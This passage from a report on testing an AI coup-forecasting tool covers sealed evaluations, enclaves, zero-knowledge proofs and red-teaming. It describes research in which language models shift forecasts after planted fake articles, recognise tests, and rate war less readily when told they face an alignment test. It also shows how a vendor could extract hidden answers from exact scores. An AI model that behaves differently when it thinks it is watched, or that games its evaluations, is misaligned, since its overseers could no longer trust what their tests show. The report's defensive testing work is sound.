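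Assembling the hidden data took a government's resources. In 2019 the main set had 26.6 million portrait photos of 12.3 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*). Developers have still been keen to take part, submitting 814 algorithms for verification and 369 for identification by September 2022, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. Neurotechnology, a company that competes in the tests, counts 451 algorithms in the current verification table, which lists one per developer.

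Test results differ far more than vendors' brochures suggest. NIST's 2018 report on identification found error rates on the same task ranging from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%. By early 2023 Idemia, one of the leaders, had a success rate of 99.88% in a test with 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026) reports that the gaps have narrowed since then. Since October 2026 NIST has required new developers to reach a minimum accuracy at verification before entering the identification test, according to Singal's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (2026).

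NIST also compares error rates between groups of people. In the comparison described in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches about 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people. It then calculates the same rate for each of 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex, and publishes the lowest and highest rates. In a 2019 report, it found that these rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Large gaps remain, according to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026). A buyer of the coup tool should ask for a similar breakdown by region.

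Under the agreement, the submitted software doesn't have to be in use or for sale, so a company can send NIST a slow, expensive version and sell a faster one. NIST's fingerprint search test covers the algorithms at the core of a search system but, according to NIST, not the system itself. An agency that relies on such a score should require the vendor to deliver the exact software the laboratory tested, and should check that the hashes of the two files match.

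### A neutral custodian

An agency that wants to test one coup-forecasting tool can't build its own NIST, but it can hire an outside custodian to do the same job on a small scale. The vendor installs the tool on the custodian's computer, the agency delivers the test cases, and the custodian runs the test and reports the score. If only the answers to the test cases are secret, the custodian can hold just those, while the vendor receives the cases, returns its forecasts and gets back a score.

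Some vendors may offer source-code escrow instead. In an ordinary escrow contract, an agent stores a copy of the source code and releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Some agents will check that the deposit is complete and compiles, but nobody runs it on test cases, so escrow would not reveal that a tool misses most coups. A deposit does help validation slightly, because a later tester can compare the dated copy with the version on sale.

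Finding a custodian that both sides trust is harder than writing the contract. Under a Pentagon agreement, military services can buy independent AI testing from Noblis, a nonprofit research company, and two partners. The agreement has a ceiling of $249 million and expires in February 2027, according to Noblis' *JAIC Factsheet* (2023), so a test that begins in March would need a successor agreement or another route. SAIC, a large defence contractor, runs a laboratory that evaluates biometric systems and can do classified work. Such companies have the secure buildings and staff with security clearances that a university usually lacks. But they also sell much to the government, and a small forecasting company may reasonably see them as rivals.

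Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for AI auditors that would also suit custodians. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait out a cooling-off period before joining a company they had audited, and work on standard terms so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. The last safeguard matters most here, because a custodian that the vendor chooses and pays knows that a harsh result may lose it the next job. The agency should therefore choose and pay the custodian, and the vendor should have the right to reject one that competes with it.

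### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which keeps its memory encrypted. In principle, even the owner of the computer can't see what is going on inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a sealed test around one:

1. The enclave starts from a program that anyone can inspect, and creates an encryption key.
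2. The chip signs a statement giving the hash of that program, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. This is remote attestation.
3. The vendor and the tester each check the hash against the published program. They then encrypt the model and the test data so that only this enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single result, with another signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data.

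No person ever holds both the model and the test data. If the vendor also serves its forecasts from an enclave after the test, each forecast can carry a signed statement that it came from a model with the same hash as the one tested, so the vendor can't secretly switch to a cheaper model.

Schnabl and colleagues tried sealed evaluation with a small language model of 8 billion parameters on enclaves that Amazon rents out. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times seems to leave out the cost of the enclave, because it matches the price of running the model on a plain processor. The enclave was also about 110 times slower.

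The enclave's price and speed are acceptable for the coup tool. If the model had to read 20,000 tokens for each of the year's 640 forecasts, processing all 12.8 million tokens would cost about $740 in the enclave, compared with $15 on the graphics chip. One enclave would take 80 days, but 40 could finish in two days for the same total cost. The enclave's limited memory is a more serious problem. It couldn't hold the full model, so it ran a compressed version with less room for text, which got 51% of the questions right on a standard test of knowledge, compared with 59% for the full model. A vendor could fairly complain that such a test had measured a worse product than the one it sells. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer graphics chips with built-in protection to run the full model, at perhaps five times the ordinary cost.

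Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker and consider who holds the machine. Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to stop an attacker with physical access. A few months later, in October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. They used it to recover the secret keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker forge the signed statement. This puts the agency's cables at risk if the machine is in the vendor's data centre, and the vendor's model at risk if it is in the agency's basement. Running the test on several makers' chips makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely, because one broken chip is enough to expose the data.

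Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, likewise warns that a hostile state might be able to forge attestations even where ordinary criminals could not. That risk is tolerable for a science foundation that uses AI to help score grant applications, the case Bicakci has in mind, but less so for an intelligence agency, whose main worry is hostile states.

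Bicakci's proposal is a design without measurements, but it addresses who decides which hash is right, which the hardware can't settle. A signed statement that program 7f3a ran is useful only to someone who knows that 7f3a is the approved program. Bicakci would have the foundation publish a signed list of approved hashes in advance, in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, but would prefer an independent body to keep the list because the foundation has an interest in its own decisions looking proper. For the coup tool, the referee from the forward test could keep the list.

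In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the tester may keep the test code secret from the vendor. A vendor should refuse this, because code that handles the model could leak parts of it through the result. It is safer to keep the test data secret and let both sides read the code that computes the score.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers that went into it, which here are the model's weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the technique to test scores. The vendor publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to one model. The vendor then runs the model on each test case and proves that weights with that hash turn that input into that output. Anyone can check the proofs, compare the outputs with the correct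 answers and work out the score. With some extra computing, the vendor can also hide the individual outputs and prove only the overall score.

A mathematical proof removes the need to trust a laboratory, a custodian or a chip, but the time it takes to make one grows roughly in line with the number of operations in the model.

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
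| Random forest (a common statistical model) | 80 | 2.9 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| LSTM (an older kind of neural network for sequences) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| nanoGPT (a miniature language model) | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |

If the coup tool were a random forest as small as this one, proving a year's 640 forecasts would take half an hour. Many academic models of political instability use only a few measures, so some real tools may not be much bigger. Proofs look far less practical for language models. Each nanoGPT proof covers a single token and needs a 219-gigabyte file. The model that Schnabl and colleagues put in their enclave is 32,000 times as large as nanoGPT, so proving one token would take almost three years if the time grew in proportion to the model's size.

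Specialised methods are much faster. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proving a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At that rate, the coup tool's 640 forecasts would take about a week if each needed only one run. But a tool may also use its language model to read the news. If it read 200,000 reports a day, as Seerist's software does, proving one day's reading would take a single machine more than five years. In April 2026, Bicakci still judged such proofs prohibitively demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters.

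Zero-knowledge proofs also protect only the model, not the test data, because the vendor has to run its model on the test cases to make the proofs. The private benchmarks that South and colleagues describe hide the data from the public but not from the company making the proofs. The method therefore can't be used when the test data are embassy cables. The agency should also insist on receiving the model's hash before it hands over the test cases. Otherwise the vendor could train a model to repeat the right answers and prove, correctly, that this model gets a perfect score.

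The method may be more useful after a test than during one. South and colleagues suggest that a customer could pick past outputs at random and challenge the vendor to prove that the tested model produced them. In daily use, the vendor would return outputs immediately and make proofs only for the few that the customer challenged. These checks would take little computation, at least for small models, and could catch a vendor that had changed its model without notice.

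### How hidden data wear out

A vendor learns something about the hidden data from every score it receives. Part of the damage comes from luck, because a vendor can test several equally good versions and advertise the one that scores best. This inflates scores more when the hidden set is small. If 30 versions would each catch 60% of coup attempts in the long run, the best will catch about 81% of a hidden set of 20. On a million cases, it would score only about a tenth of a percentage point above 60%. NIST's set of millions of photos therefore remains useful through many submissions. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported in January 2026 that the identity company Entrust had resubmitted its verification algorithm and risen from 289th place to 178th in one category. The most likely explanation was a better algorithm, whereas a similar jump on a test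 of 20 coup attempts would be very weak evidence of improvement.

A vendor that wants to cheat can learn much more from each score. Suppose a hidden set contains three suspects, and the tool must estimate the probability that each is a courier. The vendor makes the tool answer 45%, 40% and 30%. If none of them is a courier, the squared gaps between the forecasts and the outcomes add up to 0.4525. The total rises by 0.1 if the first suspect is a courier, by 0.2 if the second is, and by 0.4 if the third is. The eight possible combinations give eight different totals. So if the laboratory reports a Brier score of 0.2842, which is 0.8525 divided by three, the vendor knows that only the third suspect is a courier. With more suspects, the vendor needs a score with more decimal places to do this.

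Laboratories protect their test data in several ways. NIST limits each developer to one submission every four months in most of its face tests (*Face Technology Evaluations*, 2016, updated April 2025). For one of its fingerprint tests, it reserves the right to refuse software that tries to game the test or that accesses the computer's file system, where the software might save test data. A laboratory can also round the scores it gives vendors. If it reports only "pass" or "fail", each submission reveals at most the answer to one yes-or-no question.

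Rounding scores conflicts with reporting the kind of detail that showed how badly some face recognition algorithms did on some groups. The tester can resolve this by giving the agency the full breakdown and the vendor a rounded score. Even then, the tester has to replace the hidden cases from time to time. It can publish the retired ones so that vendors can check the answers for errors, which can go unnoticed for years while the cases are secret.

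### Relevance, live data and human analysts

Bicakci writes that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision." The same is true of the other three arrangements. They can establish that a certain model scored 85% on a certain set of cases, but those cases may have little to do with the agency's problem. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue more generally in *The Law of Evaluation* that fixed benchmarks and short tests are weak evidence of real-world performance.

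A face recognition system at a passport gate makes one comparison for each traveller, so a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 is excellent. At the same setting, a system that compares each traveller with everyone on a watch list of 100,000 people could produce about three false matches per traveller. Someone who relied on the passport gate result to buy the watch list system would be badly misled, even though that result is accurate.

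Sealing also requires a self-contained tool. A tool that draws on live news can't get it on a computer with no internet connection. The tester can record the feed and play it back, but the recording has to include everything the tool would have looked up, and if the tool searches the web freely, nobody knows in advance what it will look up. Recorded feeds of past events also bring back the problem of leakage.

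Human input is even harder to seal. Seerist's scores start from risk ratings by Control Risks, so a sealed copy would soon be using outdated ratings. If the vendor's analysts review the forecasts before release, a sealed test of the software alone will not show whether they improve or worsen them. The vendor can tell the agency how much reviewing its analysts do. If human input makes a real difference, the agency should test the whole service with ordinary forward forecasts instead of sealing it.

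### Sealing the coup tool

Hiding test data on past coups in a vault or an enclave would achieve little, because anyone can look up Powell and Thyne's list, and a language model has probably been trained on text about most of the events on it. Future coups make much better hidden data, and each quarter brings new ones. If the agency only wants to know how well the tool forecasts from open sources, it should skip the sealed evaluation and run the forward test with hashed forecasts.

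The cables are the reason to seal the evaluation. If the agency wants to know whether the tool does better with them, a custodian with cleared staff is the best choice to run the test. The vendor delivers a frozen, compiled copy of the tool, and the custodian installs it in a secure building on a machine with no outbound connection. At the end of each quarter, the custodian runs the tool for all 160 countries on the recorded news feed, then adds the cables and runs it again. The custodian keeps both sets of forecasts until the quarter they cover is over, and the referee then scores them against each other and against the baseline.

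The vendor should get only rounded overall scores for runs that include the cables. If the tool's probability for Chad jumped from 2% to 40% when the custodian added the cables, a vendor that saw both numbers could guess what the embassy had been reporting.

Under this arrangement, the vendor has to trust the custodian with its model, which is a real concession. But the custodian makes only 1,280 forecasts a year, so the work is small, and the vendor can understand a locked room and a signed contract without hiring a cryptographer. An enclave would reduce the trust required, and adding one is sensible if the vendor insists, as long as the machine stands in the custodian's building. Someone would still have to guard the machine, so an enclave would be a poor substitute for the custodian. Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal the cables to the vendor. A laboratory on NIST's model would be best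 if a dozen vendors were competing and several governments wanted the results, since it could put the same questions to all of them every quarter and publish the scores by name, but one agency testing one tool can't justify the expense.

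## Red-teaming the tool

Forward tests and sealed evaluations measure a tool's average accuracy under the conditions the test happened to include. A red team is a group of testers who try to make the tool fail in the ways an adversary or bad luck might. The coup tool could catch three-quarters of all attempts and still miss nearly all of those in countries that have shut down the internet. A year with four attempts might include none in such a country, but a red team can cut off the tool's data feed for Chad and see the effect the same afternoon. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls it a certainty that AI models in use will meet conditions absent from their training data.

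The team needs a frozen copy of the tool and a recorded news feed to edit. The custodian in a sealed evaluation already has both. Most published experiments of this kind test language models, so their numbers apply mainly to tools that use one.

### The same input twice

The team sends the tool the same feed for all 160 countries five times and compares the forecasts. A simple statistical model should return identical numbers, but a language model often won't, because it chooses its words partly at random. Even with that randomness switched off, the answers can differ. The server batches each request with other customers' requests, and the batch size can slightly change the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. The provider may also have updated the model without saying so, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

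Systems differ in how consistently they answer the same question. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) requested each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and about 96% of the variation came from differences between the inputs rather than between the repeats. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight leading models expert-written scenarios five times each, reordering the answer options each time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts about escalating a crisis, though the reordering may explain some of the disagreement.

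A buyer should worry if identical runs don't raise the same flags. If Chad gets 14%, 27%, 18%, 22% and 11% on five identical runs, and the tool raises a flag at 20%, the embassy's warning depends on chance. Combining several runs helps. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested systems that forecast share prices and found that a re-run changed 18% of decisions when the system made a single forecast, but only 9% when it took the median of eight. The re-run test has to come first, because a change in any later test means little unless it is bigger than the change from a re-run.

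### Changes that shouldn't matter

Next the team rewords the reports, reorders them, changes the date format and adds an irrelevant sentence about a ministry's office hours. In a small experiment with 24 scenarios, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that the answer stayed essentially the same after rewording in 94% of cases in one round and 100% in another, but in only 71% and 81% when the evidence was moved to the front. Some phrasings have a much larger effect. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), models answered about 70% of plainly worded yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 29% when the question began "Does it not follow that", which is worse than guessing.

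The team can also ask questions whose answers have to fit together. A coup attempt by June can't be more likely than one by December, and the chances of a coup attempt and of no coup attempt must add up to 100%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set out ten such rules. They score each violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its opposite, the score is

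−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

and a score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. Forecasts of 50% and 60% just fail. Forecasts of 1% for a coup attempt and 94% for none are only five points out, but they score 0.022, because the measure is stricter near 0 and 100%, where most coup forecasts lie. The team can run these checks in a day, without waiting for any outcomes, and forecasters that did well on them also tended to have better Brier scores. But a tool that gave every country the base rate could pass all ten.

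The results of swapping country names are harder to interpret. Jensen and colleagues put different states into otherwise identical scenarios, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or strikes most often when advising North Korea. The researchers point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate. Likewise, the same report may justify a larger increase in the coup tool's risk estimate for Chad than for Ghana, but the vendor should be able to explain the size of the difference.

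### Inputs that should yield no alarm

A placebo test gives the tool input that contains nothing it should react to. Running Montgomery's software on old game shows would have been one such test. The team empties the feed, scrambles the words, or replaces the reports from Chad with reports from Sweden. *EpiQAL* (2026) used this design to test how language models answer questions about medical articles. On one set of questions, the models got more than three-quarters right with the correct article, few with no article, and almost none with a random one, so they were evidently using the articles.

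When its news feed is empty, the coup tool should return something close to each country's long-run coup rate, or give no forecast. Flagging a country based on scrambled text is an obvious fault. Forecasts that barely change when the feed is removed are also a bad sign, because the agency is paying for a tool that is supposed to base its forecasts on the news.

Ordinary, balanced news is a subtler placebo. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that a small language model's average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five, which they treat as a known bias of such models. A coup tool with the same bias would flag countries partly because journalists wrote more about them. Doubling the dull news from one country should reveal this bias.

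### Removing a source and inventing an event

The team then reruns the forecasts, leaving out one data source at a time. If removing a single newspaper eliminates most flags, the tool is fragile, and anyone who can influence that newspaper can influence the forecasts. The test also shows whether the flags depend on leaked clues such as foreign ministries' travel warnings.

Reading a tool's explanations is no substitute for testing how its predictions respond to changed inputs. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed single news articles from the material given to a forecasting model, 1,303 times. The stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it would on an ordinary re-run. In those 107 cases, an analyst reading the explanation would not have known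 that the missing article mattered.

The team writes several short reports of invented events in the same country. In one, troops have surrounded the presidential palace. In another, the army has settled its pay dispute, and in another, a bridge has opened. The tool's estimated probability of a coup attempt should rise after the first, probably fall after the second and stay the same after the third. If it rises after all three, the tool is reacting to the amount of news. The team can also submit a report of a mutiny in the navy of Chad, which has no coast. If the probability rises after that report, the tool isn't checking reports against basic facts.

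### Staff who write the output by hand

In April 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They alleged that overseas workers had secretly completed purchases that he said AI was making. A forecasting vendor could similarly pass off the work of a few good analysts as the tool's output, using a slow-loading screen to give them time to write it.

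To check whether people are secretly writing the tool's answers, the team sends several hundred new inputs at once, at three in the morning on a public holiday in the vendor's country. Answers that don't arrive until later that morning, or that get shorter as the queue grows, suggest that staff are writing them. The inputs have to be new because staff could have prepared forecasts for the usual 160 countries in advance. If the vendor allows it, running the tool on a disconnected machine shows conclusively whether it can answer without outside help.

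Forecasts written by people may be good, but the agency would then have tested those particular people, who can resign and may not keep up when six countries are in crisis at once. They would also read the agency's questions, which could reveal what it is worried about.

### Planted data

An adversary who knows which data a tool uses can choose some of its inputs. Ships, for example, broadcast their positions by radio through a system called AIS, which has no built-in way to check that a signal is genuine. In June 2021, tracking sites showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port at Odesa.

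Planted news can greatly change the forecasts of language models. Lu and Zhang tested small models on 500 questions from forecasting sites, with an archive of 17.4 million articles to search. Adding one invented article per question pushed 56% of the forecasts they targeted across the 50% mark, and adding five pushed between 69% and 73% across. An ordinary re-run moved about 12% across. The Brier score of their best forecaster worsened from 0.18 to 0.37. Labeling the article with a major news agency rather than an obscure site made practically no difference.

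Larger models are not much safer. Zhang and Stadie showed five of them invented articles that contradicted their forecasts. On questions from prediction markets, the models switched to the article's side 74% of the time, and on political questions 88%. The researchers also rebuilt two well-known forecasting systems from published descriptions, added the article to a news archive and let each system search as usual. The results for political questions were:

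| System | Runs that found the planted article | Opposing forecasts that switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster (rebuilt) | 98% | 63% |
| xAI's Grok system (rebuilt) | 97% | 74% |

The two elaborate systems were more exposed to planted stories because they searched more thoroughly. A vendor's claim that its tool reads everything is therefore also a reason to test how planted stories affect its predictions.

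An accuracy score might never reveal the problem. On Zhang and Stadie's questions about share prices, the forecasters were right 48% of the time without the invented articles and 52% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. But the attacker was largely deciding the forecasts. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way.

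As one defence, Zhang and Stadie asked models to spot fakes. The models flagged 98% of the invented articles, but also 46% of the genuine passages. The study's best combination of defences stopped small attacks but failed against a larger one, and it discarded 39% of the genuine news. It also works only if the operator controls the archive, so it would not work for a tool that searches the open web.

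A human reader may be a better defence. Sarfati and colleagues planted a misleading article in each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81% of cases, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. An analyst who looks up the cited source before acting therefore has a fair chance of catching the fake.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to the coup tool. The effect weakened with time, from 72% of opposing share-price forecasts at seven days to 54% at thirty, so forecasts three months ahead may be harder to change. But the coup tool raises a flag at 20% rather than 50%, so a smaller increase would be enough to trigger one. One article raised Lu and Zhang's forecasts by 13 points on average.

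The red team can test whether fake news stories change the tool's flags by planting some in its own copy of the feed. Some should falsely report signs of trouble in a quiet country, and others should falsely report calm just before a coup attempt that the tool would otherwise have flagged. If a single unconfirmed story creates or removes a flag, that is a serious finding. The team should never publish the fake stories on the open web, where people would read them and other governments' tools would take them in.

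### Tools tuned for the test, and models that recognise one

A vendor that knows the standard checks can tune its tool to pass them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy certain consistency rules. It improved on those rules but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. The red team should therefore keep some checks secret. A vendor can also give the testers' account special treatment, such as a more expensive model or a human editor.

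Some language models can recognise a test without being told. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked two versions of Anthropic's Claude after each session whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of sessions in which the model brought up the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Testers who relied on such remarks in the transcripts would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

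Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it dropped to 7.3 when the prompt began with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The models also gave less weight to the chance of winning. This matters most for a product like Red Horizon, whose simulated leaders might behave more peacefully in a test than in a client's crisis. There is less obvious reason why such a sentence would change a model's estimate of the chance of a coup, though nobody seems to have checked.

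Disguising test questions can partly prevent the tool from recognising that it is being tested. The team sends them from ordinary analysts' accounts, in the usual format and at the usual pace, mixed in with real work. Realistic settings seem to help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, showed signs of judging that it was being tested roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in handmade alignment tests as in real use. In tests that simulated real use, the rate was within 2.6 times the rate in real use.

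Chupilkin recommends comparing open tests with less obvious ones, which takes a fair number of questions. If the tool gets 40 of 50 right in the open test and 32 of 50 in the disguised one, the gap could still be luck. If it gets 160 of 200 right in the open test and 128 of 200 in the disguised one, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Disguising a test can't hide a question whose content is suspicious, such as a report of a mutiny that no other newspaper mentions. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by an artificial setting from suspicion caused by the task itself. Better disguise removes only the first kind, but the second is less of a problem because a real task of the same sort would arouse the same suspicion. In a forward test every question is real, so the model has nothing to recognise, though the vendor still knows that it is being tested.

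### Running the exercise

A team for the coup tool might have five members: a regional specialist who can write believable reports, an engineer who understands the data feeds, a statistician, someone with experience of deception operations, and an analyst who will later use the tool. The agency should record who took part, what instructions they had, how long they worked and what they could see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such choices can significantly change what a red team finds, and that finding no fault doesn't show that the risk is low.

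The Air Force's traditional process is a useful model for independent testing. According to the National Academies, independent evaluators test a system under realistic conditions with the kind of people who will operate it, and a system that fails goes back to its engineers before retesting. But the program office that manages the purchase also writes the master test plan, including the thresholds for success, and its reputation usually depends on the product. A red team should write its own plan and report to someone who can refuse to use the tool, such as the official who would order an evacuation.

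Testers also need legal protection, because feeding false data to a company's system can look like a crime or a breach of the licence. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers, but vendors can still sue them. Alongside its testing rights, the agency should get a signed authorisation from the vendor that lists the testers, accounts, dates and permitted methods, and includes a promise not to sue. If the tool passes text to another company's language model, that company must also agree.

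For each fault, the team records the exact input, the output and the software version, then repeats the test to rule out chance. A person should confirm every fault that an automated scorer reports. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes typical scorers that catch 90% of real faults but also flag 30% of harmless answers. If 5% of attempts reveal a real fault, only 14% of the scorer's reports are correct. Most are false alarms because real faults are rare, as is the case with coup flags.

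After the vendor fixes the confirmed faults, the team should retest with both the failed inputs and new variants of them, since the vendor may have patched only the original cases. It should also rerun the accuracy test, because a filter that blocks planted stories could easily block the first true report of a mutiny.

### How common the faults are

Vendors reasonably object that determined testers can break almost anything, and that a list of 30 faults doesn't show whether the tool will fail once a week or once a decade. A longer list also doesn't prove that one product is worse than another, because the red team that produced it may have been more skilled or had more time.

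The team can partly answer this objection by testing a random sample of cases rather than those most likely to fail. It draws 160 country-quarters at random from the past five years, makes the same change to each and counts how many flags appear or disappear. If 12 do, the rate is 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 13%. The team can compare that with the rate from re-running the tool on unchanged inputs, or with another tool's rate on the same cases.

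Detecting rare faults takes much bigger samples. If n random trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 60 trials without a failure, that upper limit is about 5%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines this problem for rare failures, where small tests are least informative.

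The team can report that a planted story would change the flag in, say, 40% of the countries sampled. It can't estimate from the sample how often somebody will plant a story, because adversaries don't choose targets at random. A government planning to hide a coup needs a planted story to work in only one country, and it can subscribe to the tool to practise.

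## Testing whether the tool improves analysts' judgement

Forward tests and red teams examine the tool by itself, but the official who decides on an evacuation will usually read an analyst's report. An accurate tool can still make that report worse. The analyst may trust the tool too much, ignore it, or treat its forecast as new evidence when that forecast draws on reports the analyst has already read. To find out whether the tool helps, the agency has to run a trial with its own analysts.

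### Over-trust, neglect and double counting

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such a system's advice despite evidence that it is good. Both have led to deaths in air defence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) recounts how errors in the Patriot missile's tracking and identification systems, along with crews' habit of deferring to the automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

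Expertise and better software don't reliably prevent automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. In another, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work.

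Double counting is harder to notice. Suppose an analyst reads a newspaper report of a dispute over army promotions in Chad, and such reports multiply the odds of a coup attempt by nine. The base rate of 4 in 640 means odds of 1 to 159, so the report raises them to 9 to 159, a probability of 5.4%. The same report is among the coup tool's inputs and causes it to raise a flag. A flag also multiplies the odds by nine, since the tool flags 90% of attempts and 10% of other cases. If the analyst treats the flag as separate evidence, she counts the report twice and the odds become 81 to 159, a probability of 34%, which is well above the 20% threshold for evacuating the embassy.

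In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists mistakenly treated an AI's predictions as independent of what they already knew. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average the AI didn't improve their performance.

These two errors can partly cancel out. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and β the weight the person gives the AI, where 1 is full weight. When λ is greater than 1 − β/2, a more capable AI can make this person less accurate. At full weight, the threshold is an overlap of 50%. Using data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help, Kong and colleagues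 estimated β at 0.285, which gives a threshold of about 86%. Training analysts to trust the coup tool more could therefore backfire unless they also learn which reports it uses. At a minimum, the tool should list the reports behind each forecast so that analysts can discount the ones they have already used.

In some cases, the agency would do better not to show analysts the forecast. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) finds, in a related model, that when the overlap is high, either the person or the AI should decide alone.

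### Setting up the trial

The trial can use the referee and the frozen tool from the forward test:

1. Every analyst forecasts the same questions from their usual reading, recording a probability and the reports they relied on.
2. The referee picks half the analysts at random and shows them the tool's forecasts. The others get the same amount of time for a second look, because a second look can improve a forecast without any tool.
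3. Everyone records a final probability and the action they would recommend.
4. Once the outcomes are known, the referee scores the analysts alone, the tool alone, and the analysts who saw the tool.

The referee should also average each analyst's first forecast with the tool's and score the result. If that average is more accurate than the forecasts of analysts who saw the tool's output, simple averaging combines the two sources better than the analysts do.

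Scoring the tool alone matters because analysts and the tool together can do better than the analysts alone but worse than the tool alone. For example, on 100 yes-or-no questions, the tool might be right 80 times and an analyst 70 times, with independent errors.

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 56 |
| Only the tool right | 24 |
| Only the analyst right | 14 |
| Both wrong | 6 |

The analyst and the tool disagree on 38 questions. If the analyst defers to the tool on half of these, chosen at random, the analyst can expect to get 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 questions right. A trial that compared only analysts with and without the tool would show an improvement from 70 to 75, although the agency could have got 80 right by using the tool's answers alone. To beat the tool, the analyst has to settle at least 25 of the 38 disagreements correctly.

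*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a method that may make better use of the same people. A person and an AI answer separately, and a second person decides only when they disagree. If the second analyst is also right 70% of the time, this gives about 83 correct answers in 100, of which 56 are cases where the first analyst and the tool are both right and 27 are disagreements that the second analyst settles correctly. That assumes independent errors, which is optimistic because analysts will often get the same questions wrong.

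The trial needs many questions as well as many analysts, because the difference between 75 and 80 correct answers out of 100 could easily be luck. As in the forward test, the agency can get more questions by including events that happen more often, such as mutinies, large protests and dismissals of army chiefs. Recruiting serving analysts is feasible, since Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with US government intelligence analysts in 2024 to test whether a short training course helped them spot AI-generated images.

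### Experiments on military judgement

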